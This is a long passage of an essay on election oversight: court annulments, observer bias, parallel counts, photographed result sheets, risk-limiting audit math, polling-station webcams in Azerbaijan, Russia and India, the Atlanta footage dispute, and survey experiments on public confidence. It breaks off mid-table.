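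In February 2020 five judges unanimously annulled Malawi's 2019 election, calling the irregularities "widespread, systematic and grave". According to Nyasa Times' *Tippex ‘greatly undermined’ Malawi elections*, they held that the correction fluid on the result sheets was enough to show alteration without a monitor's testimony. Mmegi's *Reflections on Malawi's 2019 elections court decisions* reports that the court also found officials had verified only about a quarter of the sheets. A higher court upheld the annulment in May. The summary of its ruling in MalawiLII's *Mutharika & Anor. v Chilima & Anor* (2020) also cites duplicate, fake and unsigned sheets, and complaints the electoral commission had left unresolved.

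Chakwera won the rerun, as the Human Rights Foundation notes, but this doesn't prove that he had won in 2019. Chilima had since become his running mate, so the two no longer split the opposition vote. The rules had also changed, because the High Court of Malawi's *Constitutional Reference No. 1 of 2019* held that a president needs more than half the votes. No candidate had received that many in 2019, even by the commission's figures.

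### When observers have reasons to approve

Observers sometimes see serious problems and endorse the election anyway. For *D-Minus Elections* (2009), the political scientist Judith Kelley coded the assessments of nearly 600 international missions. The irregularities they found were the main influence on their verdicts. But among elections with similar irregularities, missions were more lenient when a harsh verdict would have hurt the interests of their member states or donors. They were also more lenient after pre-election violence, perhaps because they feared provoking more. In related work, Kelley found that missions reacted more strongly to blatant cheating on election day than to subtler administrative manipulation. This evidence is correlational, and it relies on the missions' own reports to measure how bad each election was. If missions played down problems in the body of a report as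 well as in its conclusion, the true bias is larger than Kelley could detect.

In *Can International Election Monitoring Harm Governance?* (2012), Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno studied 144 countries from 1990 to 2007 and found that high-quality monitoring on average worsened the rule of law, public administration and press freedom. They argue that governments that can no longer safely stuff ballot boxes pack courts and silence journalists instead, which does more lasting damage. This shift in methods resembles the movement of fraud between polling stations in Ghana. Nobody assigned the missions at random, so governments that were already becoming more repressive may explain part of the pattern. Simpser and Donno used statistical methods to address this problem, but those methods rest on assumptions that the data can't fully test.

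Some governments look for observers who will approve. After Azerbaijan's presidential election in October 2013, observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe rated the vote count bad or very bad in 58% of the polling stations where they observed it. Visiting members of the European Parliament and of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly jointly reported a "free, fair and transparent" process around election day. In 2018 an independent inquiry for that assembly found strong suspicions that some of its members had acted corruptly in matters concerning Azerbaijan. The inquiry doesn't show that anyone bought this verdict. But any government that can invite several groups of observers can quote the most favorable report, and most citizens don't know which groups are strict.

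The missions reply that people blame them for verdicts they never gave. Marietje Schaake, who led the EU mission in Kenya, denied that it had declared the election free and fair (Wanjohi, 2017, *European Union Denies It Declared Kenya's Elections Free and Fair*). The mission had to compare the election with Kenyan law and international standards and recommend improvements, but it did not have to certify a winner. Missions also publish later statements. By 17 August, both the EU and the Carter Center had publicly pressed the commission to put the remaining result forms online. Missions also observe much more than election day. The EU had 30 long-term observers in Kenya, who saw candidates handing out food and money during the campaign, and the Carter Center's long-term teams arrived three months before the vote.

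The documents largely support this defence, since the caveats were there from the start. But the first statement appears while public attention is high, and the full report follows months later. In Kenya the losing candidate had only a week to go to court. The EU Election Observation Mission accepted part of the criticism and said that it might delay its next preliminary statement to cover the tallying. After the October rerun, it waited five days instead of two before publishing its *Preliminary Statement* (2017) on that vote.

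### Parallel counts and photographed result sheets

In a parallel count, observers compile their own tally from polling-station result sheets and compare it with the official result. They usually work with a random sample of stations. At each one they watch the count, copy the figures from the sheet before it leaves the building, and send them to a central office, where statisticians estimate the national result and its margin of error. If the official figures fall well outside that margin, somebody has probably changed the numbers after they left the polling stations.

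Kenyan civil society groups did this in 2017 at about 1,700 polling stations. They estimated Kenyatta's share at 54.0% and Odinga's at 44.7%, each give or take 1.9 points, close to the official result. The match is good evidence that tampering in transmission did not change the winner, but it doesn't show that the ballots themselves were genuine. If someone stuffs a ballot box before the count, the false votes appear on the result sheet and therefore in both the official tally and the groups' estimate.

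*Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud* (2015) describes an experiment that Michael Callen and James Long ran during Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election. Officials had to post a result sheet outside each polling centre. The researchers photographed these sheets and compared them with the results later certified in Kabul. The figures differed at 78% of the centres where comparison was possible. Some differences may have been corrections or honest mistakes, but candidates connected to election officials tended to gain votes.

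Researchers randomly chose about half of the experiment's 471 polling centres and, on election day, gave officials there a letter saying they would photograph the sheet and compare it with the certified result. The letter reduced theft of and damage to election materials by about 60%, and votes for politically connected candidates by about 25%. Knowing that someone would keep a copy of the number they wrote down was enough to change officials' behaviour, even if they met no observer during the count.

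A second experiment tested similar letters at 1,001 polling centres in Uganda's February 2011 presidential election. One version announced the photographs, another reminded officials of the fine and prison sentence for false reporting, and a third did both. A control group of 320 centres got no letter. When researchers returned the next day, 77.5% of the result sheets that the law required officials to display were missing, so most voters could not check the count at their own polling centre.

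Receiving any of the letters reduced missing sheets by 5.6 percentage points across the whole sample, and by 10.8 points outside the north, where the researchers had sampled only districts affected by conflict. People who make up figures tend to end them with neighbouring digits, as in 34 or 21, more often than the 18% expected by chance. The letters made such endings 7.9 points less common in the winning candidates' totals. The effect on votes for President Yoweri Museveni was much less clear, appearing only after the researchers excluded centres where he had unusually many or few votes.

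Among centres with a photographed sheet, the letters seemed to reduce Museveni's vote count more on the photographs than in the official results. This may be because higher officials added some of the missing votes back, but the researchers had no other evidence of this, and the centres that displayed their sheets were not a random group. The method cost about $40 per centre. The researchers estimated that the EU's mission to the same election spent about $6,220 per centre visited, though a full mission does much more than check sheets.

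### Venezuela, 2024

Venezuela's opposition carried out a much larger check of result sheets in the presidential election of 28 July 2024. When polls close, each voting machine prints a sheet of its totals, and party witnesses are entitled to a copy. The electoral council declared President Nicolás Maduro the winner with about 51% of the vote. It blamed a cyberattack for delays and never published the results for individual polling stations. Opposition witnesses had collected the sheets from 83.5% of the machines, and the opposition put scans online. The sheets showed about 7.3 million votes for its candidate, Edmundo González, and 3.3 million for Maduro.

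The witnesses did not collect a random sample, so the missing sheets might have favoured Maduro. But if the machines that produced the missing sheets recorded about as many votes as the others, they held only a little over two million. Maduro would have lost by about 1.8 million even if he had received all of those votes.

The government's supporters called the sheets forgeries. A small panel of United Nations experts, invited by the electoral council, examined a sample and found that every sheet had the security features of genuine ones. The council could have exposed a forgery by publishing its own results for the same machines. As in Kenya, its refusal to do so counted against it. The Carter Center had only 17 observers and experts in the country, far too few to check the count directly. Within two days it concluded that the election could not be considered democratic, citing the council's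 failure to publish detailed results.

Maduro stayed in office anyway. Venezuela's supreme court, which his allies controlled, endorsed the official result in August, and he began a new term in January 2025. In Kenya and Malawi, judges independent of the government had used similar records to order new elections.

### Risk-limiting audits

Result sheets can show that officials changed the totals after the count, but finding out whether people or machines miscounted the ballots requires examining the ballots themselves. A risk-limiting audit, which the statistician Philip Stark introduced in 2008, checks randomly drawn paper ballots until it would very probably have caught a wrong outcome. With a 5% risk limit, if the reported winner actually lost, the audit has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count, which corrects the result.

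Suppose the official count gives candidate A 55% and candidate B 45%, a margin of 10 points. The simplest version, called ballot polling, works like this:

1. Officials publish the result and a list of where they have stored every paper ballot.
2. They roll dice in public to produce a random number, which a computer program uses to choose the ballots. Nobody can know in advance which ballots it will pick.
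3. Auditors start with a score of 1 and read the chosen ballots by eye. For each vote for A they multiply the score by 1.1, which is A's reported share divided by one half. For each vote for B they multiply it by 0.9.
4. They stop when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the 5% risk limit. If the score stays too low, they draw more ballots and may eventually count them all.

If the first 600 ballots include 330 for A and 270 for B, the score is

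1.1³³⁰ × 0.9²⁷⁰ ≈ 20.2

and the audit can stop. If they instead split 315 to 285, A is still ahead in the sample, but the score is about 1.0 and the auditors have to continue.

The risk limit holds because the score is unlikely to reach 20 if the official result is wrong. In a true tie, half the ballots multiply the score by 1.1 and half by 0.9, which averages to exactly 1. The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't borrow has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching $20. If B really won, the chance is even lower. This holds however many ballots the auditors check, so they can look at the score after every ballot without weakening the guarantee.

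Mark Lindeman, Stark and Vincent Yates published a formula for the average number of ballots needed when the reported shares are correct. With margin m and risk limit α, it is approximately

[ln(1/α) + ½ ln(1 + m)] / [½(1 + m) ln(1 + m) + ½(1 − m) ln(1 − m)]

For m = 0.10 and α = 0.05, this gives 608 ballots. An unlucky sample can need many more.

Auditors need far fewer if the voting system keeps a separate record of how it read each ballot. They can then draw a ballot, find its record and see whether the two match. To turn a true tie into a 10-point lead by misreading B's votes as A's, a machine would have to misread at least 5% of the ballots. The chance of drawing 59 ballots without finding any of these errors is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The formula in Lindeman and Stark's *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (2012) is slightly more cautious, so that a few small discrepancies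 don't automatically force a full count:

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − m / 2.078)

This gives 61 ballots, the number needed if every sampled ballot matches its record or has only errors that hurt the winner. Discrepancies in the winner's favour increase that number. The 608 figure, by contrast, is an average.

| Reported margin | Ballot polling, average | Comparing ballots with their records, no discrepancies |
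|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 153 | 30 |
| 10 points | 608 | 61 |
| 2 points | about 15,000 | 310 |
| 1 point | about 60,000 | 622 |

Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of ballots to check in ballot polling but only doubles it in the comparison method. The size of the electorate barely matters, so a large state with a 10-point margin needs to check about as many ballots as a small state with the same margin.

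For a wrong winner caused by miscounting, the audit's detection probability d is at least 0.95, whatever caused the miscount. None of the other checks described so far comes with a comparable guarantee. But the audit is not designed to catch fraud too small to change the winner, and its guarantee holds only if the paper ballots record what voters chose and officials keep all of them, add none and know where each one is. If someone replaces a box of ballots before the audit, auditors who count accurately will still confirm a false result. Lindeman and Stark therefore recommend checking seals, storage records and ballot numbers first.

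Voting machines can also print the wrong vote on a paper ballot. For a study published in 2020, Matthew Bernhard and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran a mock election in which the machines secretly changed one vote on every participant's printed ballot. Without prompting, only 40% of participants looked over their ballots, and 6.6% reported the error to a poll worker. An audit of those ballots would have missed the changed votes, because it would have checked only whether the printed votes were counted correctly.

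## Do cameras and livestreams expose fraud or calm suspicion?

A camera can record all day in a polling station, even one that no observer reaches, and other people can check the recording later. Governments can also point to the cameras when critics allege fraud. Azerbaijan, Russia and India have all put cameras in polling stations on a large scale, and many American counties film their vote counts.

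### Azerbaijan: less stuffing, stranger totals

Azerbaijan was the first country to install webcams in polling stations, starting with about 500. Officials chose which stations got cameras, so Sjoberg (2012) compared stations that had them with similar ones that didn't, matching them on size, district, past turnout and competitiveness. Reported turnout was lower at the stations with cameras, and Sjoberg interprets this as a fall in ballot stuffing. An earlier study by Erik Herron also found lower turnout where there were webcams, and *Azerbaijan Webcam Redux* (2010) provides extra data for that study.

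Sjoberg then checked the final digits of vote totals for signs of invented numbers, as the researchers in Uganda had. In an honest count, about a tenth of the totals should end in each digit from 0 to 9. A chi-square test measures how far the actual totals depart from that pattern. For each digit, it squares the difference between the actual and expected number of totals and divides by the expected number, then it adds up the ten results. If 500 stations report, the expected number for each digit is 50. If 80 totals end in 0 and the other digits share the rest equally, the sum is 20. Chance alone would produce a sum above 16.9 only 5% of the time.

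The digits fitted the random pattern at stations without cameras (p = 0.61) but departed from it at stations with cameras, at the 5% significance level. Sjoberg concludes that officials who could no longer stuff boxes on camera made up the totals instead. This is plausible, because a webcam can show someone stuffing a box but can't show whether the total on the result sheet agrees with the ballots. The statistical evidence is weaker than the conclusion, though. One group passing the test and the other failing it doesn't show that the two groups differ, and matching can't remove differences that nobody measured.

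Sjoberg's "Autocratic Adaptation" argues in its abstract, reproduced on the blog Election Updates, that autocrats can allow webcams because the ruling party's vote share doesn't fall. Herron's results don't entirely agree, since support for the government's side in a referendum was lower at polling stations with webcams.

Some poll workers appear to have cheated despite the cameras. RFE/RL reported that webcam footage from Azerbaijan's April 2018 presidential election appeared to show workers switching a ballot box while they briefly blocked the camera's view.

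### Russia's 180,000 webcams

Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, proposed webcams for every Russian polling station in December 2011, days after allegations of fraud in the parliamentary election set off mass protests. *Essays on the Political Economy of Development* (Faikina, 2022) quotes one of his reasons as "to knock out those who want to delegitimize the power in the country". Good Authority's *Implications of Finding that Webcams Shift Locus of Electoral Fraud* (2012) suggested another motive. Clips filmed by individuals had exposed the December fraud, and official cameras might push officials towards kinds of fraud that are harder to show the public.

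The system was ready for the presidential election of 4 March 2012. East-West Digital News' *From St. Petersburg to Vladivostok, 180,000 webcams monitored Russia’s presidential election* reports that up to 400,000 people watched at once, an average of about five per streaming station. The state paid 13 billion rubles, or about $430 million. Estimates of the full cost, including the share paid by the state telecoms company Rostelecom, ranged from $840 million in The Christian Science Monitor's *Putin's answer to polling fraud* to $1 billion in The Moscow Times (2012).

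The cameras recorded about 500 years of video, so live viewers could see only a tiny part of it. Before the vote, Lilia Shibanova, head of the independent monitoring group Golos, told The Moscow Times (2012) that access to the archive would be crucial because most experienced observers would be busy in polling stations on election day. Russian Election Monitor's *No public video broadcast from the polling stations during the September elections* (2021) reports that people found most violations by going through recordings afterwards, and that hundreds of clips of ballot stuffing and other fraud appeared online.

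Officials sometimes acted on the footage. A video from polling station 1402 in Dagestan showed men feeding in ballots one after another. TASS reported that Vladimir Churov, the head of the Central Election Commission, called this a "fatal error" by staff who had processed ballots from people who voted at home too early. The commission still annulled the station's result.

Astrakhan, which elected a mayor on the same day, was a harder test. Official results gave the ruling party's candidate about 60% and Oleg Shein about 30%. Shein went on hunger strike and used the webcam footage to argue that officials had broken the rules across the city. Churov confirmed violations at 128 of the city's 202 polling stations, but a judge upheld the result, according to The Moscow Times' *Disputed Astrakhan Mayoral Vote Upheld* (2012). TASS reported Shein's complaint that the judge had refused to accept video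 evidence, although another court in the city did study the recordings before dismissing his claim. According to Shein's account in Caucasian Knot's *Shein received the verdicts of the courts dismissing his claim of annulment* (2012), the courts accepted that officials had not shown observers the marks on the ballots during the count, but held that this didn't affect the outcome. Video was little help against that argument, because it could show officials hiding the marks but not what the marks were.

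### Volunteers against the archive rules

The commission stopped the broadcasts for four years after 2012. When it brought them back in 2016, it also began to restrict access to the recordings. In 2012 people could request them from a ministry archive. According to Russian Election Monitor, by the 2018 presidential election applicants had to allege a specific violation to the regional election commission before they could get the footage, and the commission usually replied that it had found none.

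Volunteers got around this by recording the public streams live. They saved video from about 8,000 of the 46,046 stations that had cameras in 2018. They counted everyone who put a ballot in the box, which took seven or eight hours per station, and compared the number with the official turnout. Another group recounted most of the recordings, and the two counts differed by no more than 10 to 15 voters.

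The worst results came from Kabardino-Balkaria, in the North Caucasus. At one station in its capital, the official record showed 2,040 ballots, but volunteers saw 495 people vote. Kankiya reports in *Who Monitors the Vote-Riggers* that turnout at the 84 stations volunteers reviewed was 34.6%, against an official 91.8%. The official figure is for the whole republic, and the comparison probably overstates the fraud. Kankiya also gives an average excess of 939 votes per station, which would put official turnout at those 84 stations nearer 67%. Even then, volunteers saw no voter for almost half of the recorded votes.

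Investigators almost always refused to open criminal cases. The commission destroyed the official recordings in March 2019, a month after Golos published the volunteers' findings. Kankiya suspects that the findings were the reason, though the date also fits the commission's current rule of keeping footage for at least one year.

Elsewhere, the cameras seem to have deterred some fraud. In 2018 the commission told regional officials to install them at stations with more than 1,000 registered voters. Stations just above and just below that line should be alike in other ways, so Faikina's *Illusive Transparency* compares them, using data from 26 regions. Those just above were about 60 percentage points more likely to have cameras and recorded about 25 fewer votes for Putin. Because crossing the line added cameras at only about 60% of stations, the estimated effect of a camera is 25 divided by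 0.6, or about 42 votes, which is 8.3% of his usual total. Votes for other candidates didn't change, which suggests that the cameras didn't simply frighten people away from voting.

Faikina roughly estimates that cameras took away 533,000 of Putin's votes in these regions, but about 330,000 reappeared at nearby stations without cameras. Fraud moved between stations in Ghana in much the same way. Turnout at the Russian stations without cameras didn't rise noticeably, so officials there had probably changed the count.

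The 1,000-voter rule also left most of the countryside unwatched. Cameras covered 82% of urban stations but only 14% of rural ones, where fraud was more common. The pattern was starker in regional elections that September, when local officials had more say. Golos' opinion piece *How did installation of video cameras influence voter turnout numbers* (2019) found that in Novosibirsk region, only 15 of the 744 stations reporting turnout above 50%, a possible sign of ballot stuffing, had cameras. The piece attributes this to officials wanting to hide fraud, though poor rural internet connections may explain part of the gap.

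Before the 2021 parliamentary election, the commission closed the public website and let only election officials, candidates and parties watch (The Moscow Times' *Voting Monitor Slams Russia’s Election Livestream Restrictions* (2021)). Officials said this would save money because voting would now last three days (*Elections In A Vacuum*). Golos called the closure an attempt to hide what would happen. For the elections of September 2026, the commission planned to put cameras in more than 88,000 premises and send the video to an official portal and supervised viewing centres. Its head, Ella Pamfilova, described the cameras as an extra level of public oversight. She also said that closing the public feed had prevented "provocations" by Russia's enemies (Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Более 88 тысяч помещений оснастят камерами в единый день голосования* (2026)). By then Golos, which had published the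 volunteers' work, had shut down.

### India: more cameras, less access

India's Election Commission also uses "webcasting", but the live video goes mainly to officials' control rooms. It covered about half of polling stations in the 2024 national election, and in 2025 the commission decided to extend it to nearly all of them. Over the same period, the commission made the footage harder to obtain.

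The first change came after the Punjab and Haryana High Court ordered the commission in December 2024 to give the lawyer Mehmood Pracha records of a state election, including video. Within two weeks, on the commission's recommendation, the government amended the election rules so that the public's right to inspect election papers no longer covered electronic records such as camera footage.

In the second change, on 30 May 2025, the commission told state officials they could destroy footage 45 days after the result unless someone had challenged the election in court, The Wire reported. The commission said people had been using footage to spread "malicious narratives". SabrangIndia called the new limit a sharp reversal of guidelines issued the year before, under which officials kept some footage for up to a year. When Pracha sought video from inside polling stations in the 2024 national election,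 the commission told the Delhi High Court that footage held by the capital's seven district election officers no longer existed, according to The Wire.

The commission's main argument is privacy. Footage shows who voted and who stayed away, but not how anyone voted. In a statement reported by India TV (2025), the commission said a party that did badly at one polling station could use the video to work out who had probably failed to support it and then harass them. It also said the law doesn't require the cameras, which are an internal management tool. The opposition leader Rahul Gandhi alleged rigging in the 2024 Maharashtra state election and wanted the footage released. He accused the commission of "erasing evidence" (Kerala Kaumudi's *'45 days, not 1 year'* (2025)).

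The privacy concern is reasonable. In 2010 the Venice Commission, a European body of constitutional lawyers, and the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe advised the country of Georgia to drop its polling-station cameras, because voters might feel intimidated even if their ballots stayed secret. But this is a reason to keep footage off the internet, not to stop a candidate from inspecting it under a court's supervision.

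The 45-day limit matches the deadline for challenging a result, so footage is kept if someone files a case in time. But a challenger may need the footage to find out whether there is a case. In Russia, volunteers published their findings eleven months after the vote. Under India's rule, they would have had six weeks to obtain the recordings, watch them and go to court.

### A real video and a false story in Atlanta

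Many American counties stream their vote counts. Arizona law requires live video of ballots in the counting room, and counties must keep the recordings as public records at least until the deadline for challenging the election. Streams can also create suspicion. When the feed from Washoe County, Nevada, went dark overnight during the 2022 count, people online took the outage as a sign of tampering. The county said the software had lost its connection after staff went home and its security cameras had kept recording.

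The best-known case of misread footage came from State Farm Arena in Atlanta, where Fulton County, Georgia, counted postal ballots in the 2020 presidential election. On 3 December 2020, lawyers for Donald Trump's campaign showed state senators excerpts of the arena's security footage. They said election workers had waited for observers and reporters to leave, then pulled "suitcases" of illegal ballots from under a table and scanned some of them several times. The video was genuine and showed workers taking containers from under a table late at night with no party observers in the room.

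State investigators watched footage of the hours before that moment. The containers were standard ballot carriers. At about 10 p.m., with observers and reporters still present, workers had packed uncounted ballots into the carriers and put them under the table because they thought they were done for the night. Observers left as the staff packed up. State officials then objected to the early stop, so the workers took the ballots out and resumed counting. Republican observers swore that someone had told them counting was over, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone had ordered them to leave.

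The paper ballots provided a separate check. Georgia had already counted all five million by hand during a risk-limiting audit in November and confirmed that Joe Biden had won by about 12,000 votes. Scanning a ballot three times adds two votes to the machine count but no extra paper, so large-scale repeat scanning would have shown up as a gap between the two counts. The hand count couldn't have identified forged ballots, so investigators had to check for those using the earlier footage, which showed where the ballots in the carriers had come from.

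A monitor who watched Fulton County's count for the State Election Board reported sloppiness and disorganisation but no dishonesty. The board closed its investigation in June 2023 after finding the fraud allegations unsubstantiated.

Two of the workers in the video, Ruby Freeman and her daughter Shaye Moss, received many threats. They sued Rudy Giuliani, Trump's lawyer, who had repeatedly accused them of fraud, and in December 2023 a federal jury ordered him to pay them about $148 million. The jury decided only the amount, as the judge had already held Giuliani liable because he failed to hand over evidence. The official investigations are therefore better evidence of what happened in the arena than the verdict is. The threats also support part of the Indian commission's case, since they show what can happen when strangers can identify people in election footage.

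### Does watching make people more confident?

No published study seems to compare people who watched a polling-station stream with similar people who didn't. Russia's 400,000 simultaneous viewers show that people were interested, but some of them were probably looking for fraud. In ACE Project's *Use of Cameras/Webcams in Polling Stations as Confidence Building Measures* (2014), a discussion among election specialists, one contributor knew of no internal assessment of the cameras in Russia or Ukraine and warned that cameras could reduce confidence if voters feared for the secrecy of their ballots. The remaining evidence is mostly officials' impressions.

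The closest evidence is Faikina's survey experiment, run two weeks before Russia's 2019 local elections. A random half of 1,097 people were told that many polling stations would have webcams and that anyone could watch online. In this group, 34.4% fully trusted the results, compared with 29.6% in the other. That difference is significant only at the 10% level, and it is not significant after correcting for the testing of several outcomes. Faikina's shorter summary, *Illusive Transparency*, omits both caveats. There is firmer evidence that hearing about the webcams raised the share who intended to vote from 49% to 60% among people who hadn't known about transparent ballot boxes, another safeguard.

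None of these people watched a stream as part of the experiment, and only 15% of those told about the webcams said they planned to watch one. If the effect on trust is real, it came from knowing that cameras existed. This is a good example of transparency theater, because a government could get the same benefit from cameras that showed nothing useful.

### What useful video requires

The camera has to cover the step where cheating is effective. If officials invent totals, a close-up of the signed result sheet is more useful than twelve hours of ballot-box footage and costs far less, as the photographs in Afghanistan and Uganda showed. The people under observation also shouldn't choose where the cameras go. Choosing the polling stations by lottery would have prevented what happened in Novosibirsk.

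The footage then has to be kept until the review is finished, and outsiders need a way to get it without first proving an offence. Privacy can justify restricting who sees the footage and where, but it is a weak reason to let the organisation being filmed hold the only copy.

Viewers also need the complete recording and some knowledge of normal procedure to interpret the footage. It helps a great deal to have a separate number to compare it with, such as the official turnout figures the volunteers had in Kabardino-Balkaria or the hand count in Georgia. An excerpt from an AI company's logs could mislead in the same way as the Atlanta clip, whether a critic or the company chose it.

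Finally, a body independent of the people on film has to be willing to act. Without one, even a high chance of detection may deter nobody. Officials in Kabardino-Balkaria inflated turnout while cameras streamed their polling stations to the whole country, and they had little reason to expect prosecution.

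## When does observer access change public confidence?

Hearing about webcams may have made some Russians trust their elections slightly more, though few planned to watch. Researchers in other countries have run similar experiments on observers, official videos and audits. They usually tell a random part of their sample about a safeguard, then ask everyone how much they trust the election. Most effects are small, and people often respond to features of a check that reveal little about whether it would catch fraud.

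### Observers' verdicts in Tunisia

*The Promise and Limits of Election Observers in Building Election Credibility* (Bush and Prather, 2017) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in the week after Tunisia's parliamentary election of October 2014. Two groups of about 400 people each were told that American or Tunisian observers had monitored the vote. One group then heard praise from the observers' reports, such as for clean campaigns, and got a flier with a thumbs-up. The other heard criticism, including allegations of vote buying, and got a flier with a thumbs-down. Both accounts were true, since the observers had praised the election overall but also listed faults. A control group of about 200 heard nothing about observers.

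Tunisians who heard observers' praise rated the election's credibility 0.10 points higher on a 1-to-4 scale than those who heard criticism (p = 0.08). Neither group differed clearly from the control group, and the observers' nationality made no difference. However, among voters for Ennahda, the Islamist party that came second, criticism lowered the rating by 0.38 points, while praise did not raise it. Most Tunisians already trusted the election, so praise could do little to increase their confidence.

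Two months later, the same researchers interviewed 1,107 people after the presidential run-off, this time varying only who the observers were. Bush and Prather (2018) report in *Who's There?* that hearing about observers had no effect on average, but that observers from the Arab League raised the election's credibility the most, mainly among people who had not supported the winner. International experts had criticised the League's missions for working without a standard method, but Tunisians were more likely to see its observers as both capable and unbiased than observers from the United States, the African Union or Tunisia itself. Bush and Prather suspect that a shared language and history made the League's observers seem well informed, and that its members' conflicting loyalties made the observers seem neutral.

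The evidence for the League's effect is fairly weak (p = 0.07 against the control group). It also doesn't show Tunisians were wrong, because all the observer groups had endorsed the election, which was generally clean. But it suggests that observers gain public trust by looking capable and neutral to local people, who may not know or care what specialists think of their methods.

Bush and Prather found a similar pattern elsewhere in a later book. The mere presence of international monitors did not raise trust in any of the countries they studied. Trust was modestly higher after positive reports than after negative ones in Tunisia and the United States, but not in the country of Georgia. Describing monitors as capable and unbiased may help. *Communicating with Voters to Build Trust in the U.S. Election System* (Bergeron-Boutin, Clayton and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2016 experiment in which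 Americans became more confident after reading about such monitors. It also cites a 2022 survey in which 61% of Americans said non-partisan poll watchers would raise their confidence, compared with 43% for partisan ones. The survey figures are people's predictions of their own reactions, which may be wrong.

A government can weaken the effect of critical observers by also inviting friendly ones. *Competing Verdicts*, a survey experiment in Turkey by Donno and Davutoglu, found that people who saw conflicting verdicts thought better of an election than people who saw only the criticism. The friendly delegations at Azerbaijan's 2013 election may have helped its government in this way.

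### Signatures on a result sheet

Mbozi (2024), in *When Do Voters See Fraud?*, used a conjoint experiment to test how people judge the result sheets that became important in Kenya and Malawi. The 250 Kenyans and 140 Malawians, recruited online, each saw three pairs of invented result sheets and picked the one they considered more reliable in each pair. The sheets varied at random in whether the presiding officer, the agents of the two main parties and a non-partisan observer had signed them, and in whether somebody had crossed out a vote total and written in another.

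Each signature made people 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to choose a sheet. Signatures from both parties' agents had the largest effect, at 34 points over a sheet with neither. This held whether or not respondents trusted the electoral commission or could name an observer group. Respondents also valued the signature of an agent from the party they opposed. Who signed mattered as well as how many, since in follow-up questions, sheets signed only by two rival agents caused about as little concern as sheets with three signatures, from an official, one agent and an observer.

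That is a sensible judgement, because each agent has a reason to report cheating by the other side. But signatures mattered about as much on sheets with altered totals as on clean ones. A genuine signature offers no protection if somebody changes the sheet later, as lawyers alleged had happened in Malawi. Respondents could not tell when the alteration was made. Mbozi had also told them that a signature was a useful sign of involvement in the count, which probably increased its effect. The sample was more educated than the population of either country.

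### Videos, posters and letters from officials

American election offices have tried to raise confidence by explaining their own safeguards. Just after the November 2022 midterms, Gaudette, Hill and colleagues, in *Can Official Messaging on Trust in Elections Break Through Partisan Polarization?*, showed 8,338 Americans either official videos or commercials. Videos from people's own state or county raised trust in their state's elections by an average of 0.12 points on a four-point scale. The effect ranged from 0.07 in Los Angeles County to 0.21 in Texas, and Republicans responded as well as Democrats. The videos didn't change people's intention to vote.

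The results are some evidence that people in these experiments were not guessing the purpose and giving the answer the researchers wanted. Videos about people's own state mainly raised trust in that state's elections, while videos from Virginia and Arizona raised trust in other states' elections but not clearly in viewers' own state. An undated research summary, *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence*, also reports that graphics about an audit raised confidence only in the place audited.

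Gaudette and colleagues found that two videos with different content had almost the same effect on trust. The Virginia video appealed to patriotism and introduced local election clerks, but gave little information about procedures. The Arizona video explained in detail how Maricopa County protects the vote, and may have done slightly more to reduce belief in fraud. The graphics about audits also worked whether they described the process, the results or both.

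More detail can be less persuasive. In July 2024, Boudreau, Kousser and Uribe tested posters and videos about election safeguards on 1,515 people in the San Francisco Bay Area (*Should public information campaigns use videos or posters to increase trust*). The posters had no effect. Both videos raised trust, but a short one about a few core checks worked better than one that covered the same checks and then listed dozens more. If viewers had judged by the number of safeguards, the more detailed video should have worked better. They may have found it dull, or wondered why an election needed so much protection.

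*Surfacing Electoral Processes*, a preprint, reports three field experiments with Californian election offices. Letters and emails explaining how elections work consistently raised trust, often most among voters with no party preference. They also raised turnout "with some consistency", but the researchers had not registered that analysis in advance, so the finding needs a repeat test. MIT Election Lab's *Voter confidence* reports that earlier research found only a weak causal link between confidence and turnout, so it would be surprising if trust were the cause. A letter from an election office may also remind people to vote. The preprint proposes livestreams and office tours too, but it tested only printed and emailed messages.

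### The Maricopa County tours

Maricopa County, Arizona, offered tours of its election facilities after the 2020 election, when many residents believed officials had rigged the vote. Visitors spent up to two hours with an experienced election worker. They looked at the counting machines and their exposed wiring, saw where the office stored results, and tried checking voters' signatures themselves. The office did not screen visitors and welcomed hostile questions. Richer's *Can Election Facility Tours Improve Voter Confidence?* reports a survey of 329 people who took a tour in 2024. Their average confidence rose from 3.63 to 3.86 on a four-point scale, and from 3.14 to 3.58 among the 76 Republicans.

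These are large gains for an afternoon. Visitors as a whole gained 0.23 points out of a possible 0.37, and Republicans gained about half of what they could have. National news can't explain the change, because visitors answered the questions just before and just after the tour.

The survey still can't show how much the tours would do for the public. People chose to come, and a starting average of 3.63 suggests that most of them already trusted the office. Committed sceptics who stayed away might have reacted differently. Fewer than a third of the year's visitors answered the optional survey, so those who left annoyed may be missing. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from what visitors learned and how much from politeness to hosts who had just spent two hours with them. Richer ran the office that gave the tours, though two university researchers analysed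 the data. The office could have solved most of these problems by inviting a random half of the people on a waiting list, then surveying everyone on the list a month later.

Even if tours were proven to raise confidence, that wouldn't show the confidence was warranted. A visitor can see that a machine on display has no network cable, but can't check what software it runs or whether it counted the ballots correctly. A dishonest election office could give much the same tour. Maricopa's visitors had better reasons for trust: the county used paper ballots, and bipartisan observers could check the count itself.

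### What people want from an audit

An audit is a better test of whether public confidence depends on substance, because it produces a finding. *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* (Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, 2023) reports two main experiments on a sample of 2,000 Americans.

In the first experiment, all four groups read that a Democrat had won a recent presidential race. One group read nothing more. The other three also read that audits had not changed the outcome. Of these three, one group also read that an audit in one state had found a 0.02% difference in the total vote count, and another read that the difference was 1%.

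Hearing only that audits had taken place did not raise people's confidence. Hearing the error rate slightly raised their confidence that the right candidate had won, but not that the election was secure or that officials had counted votes as intended. Error rates of 1% and 0.02% had nearly the same effect (0.055 and 0.060), even though the first is fifty times the second and about four times Joe Biden's winning margin in Georgia in 2020.

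The second was a conjoint experiment. Each person compared three pairs of counties and chose the one whose result inspired more confidence. The researchers varied six features:

| Feature | Versions | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|
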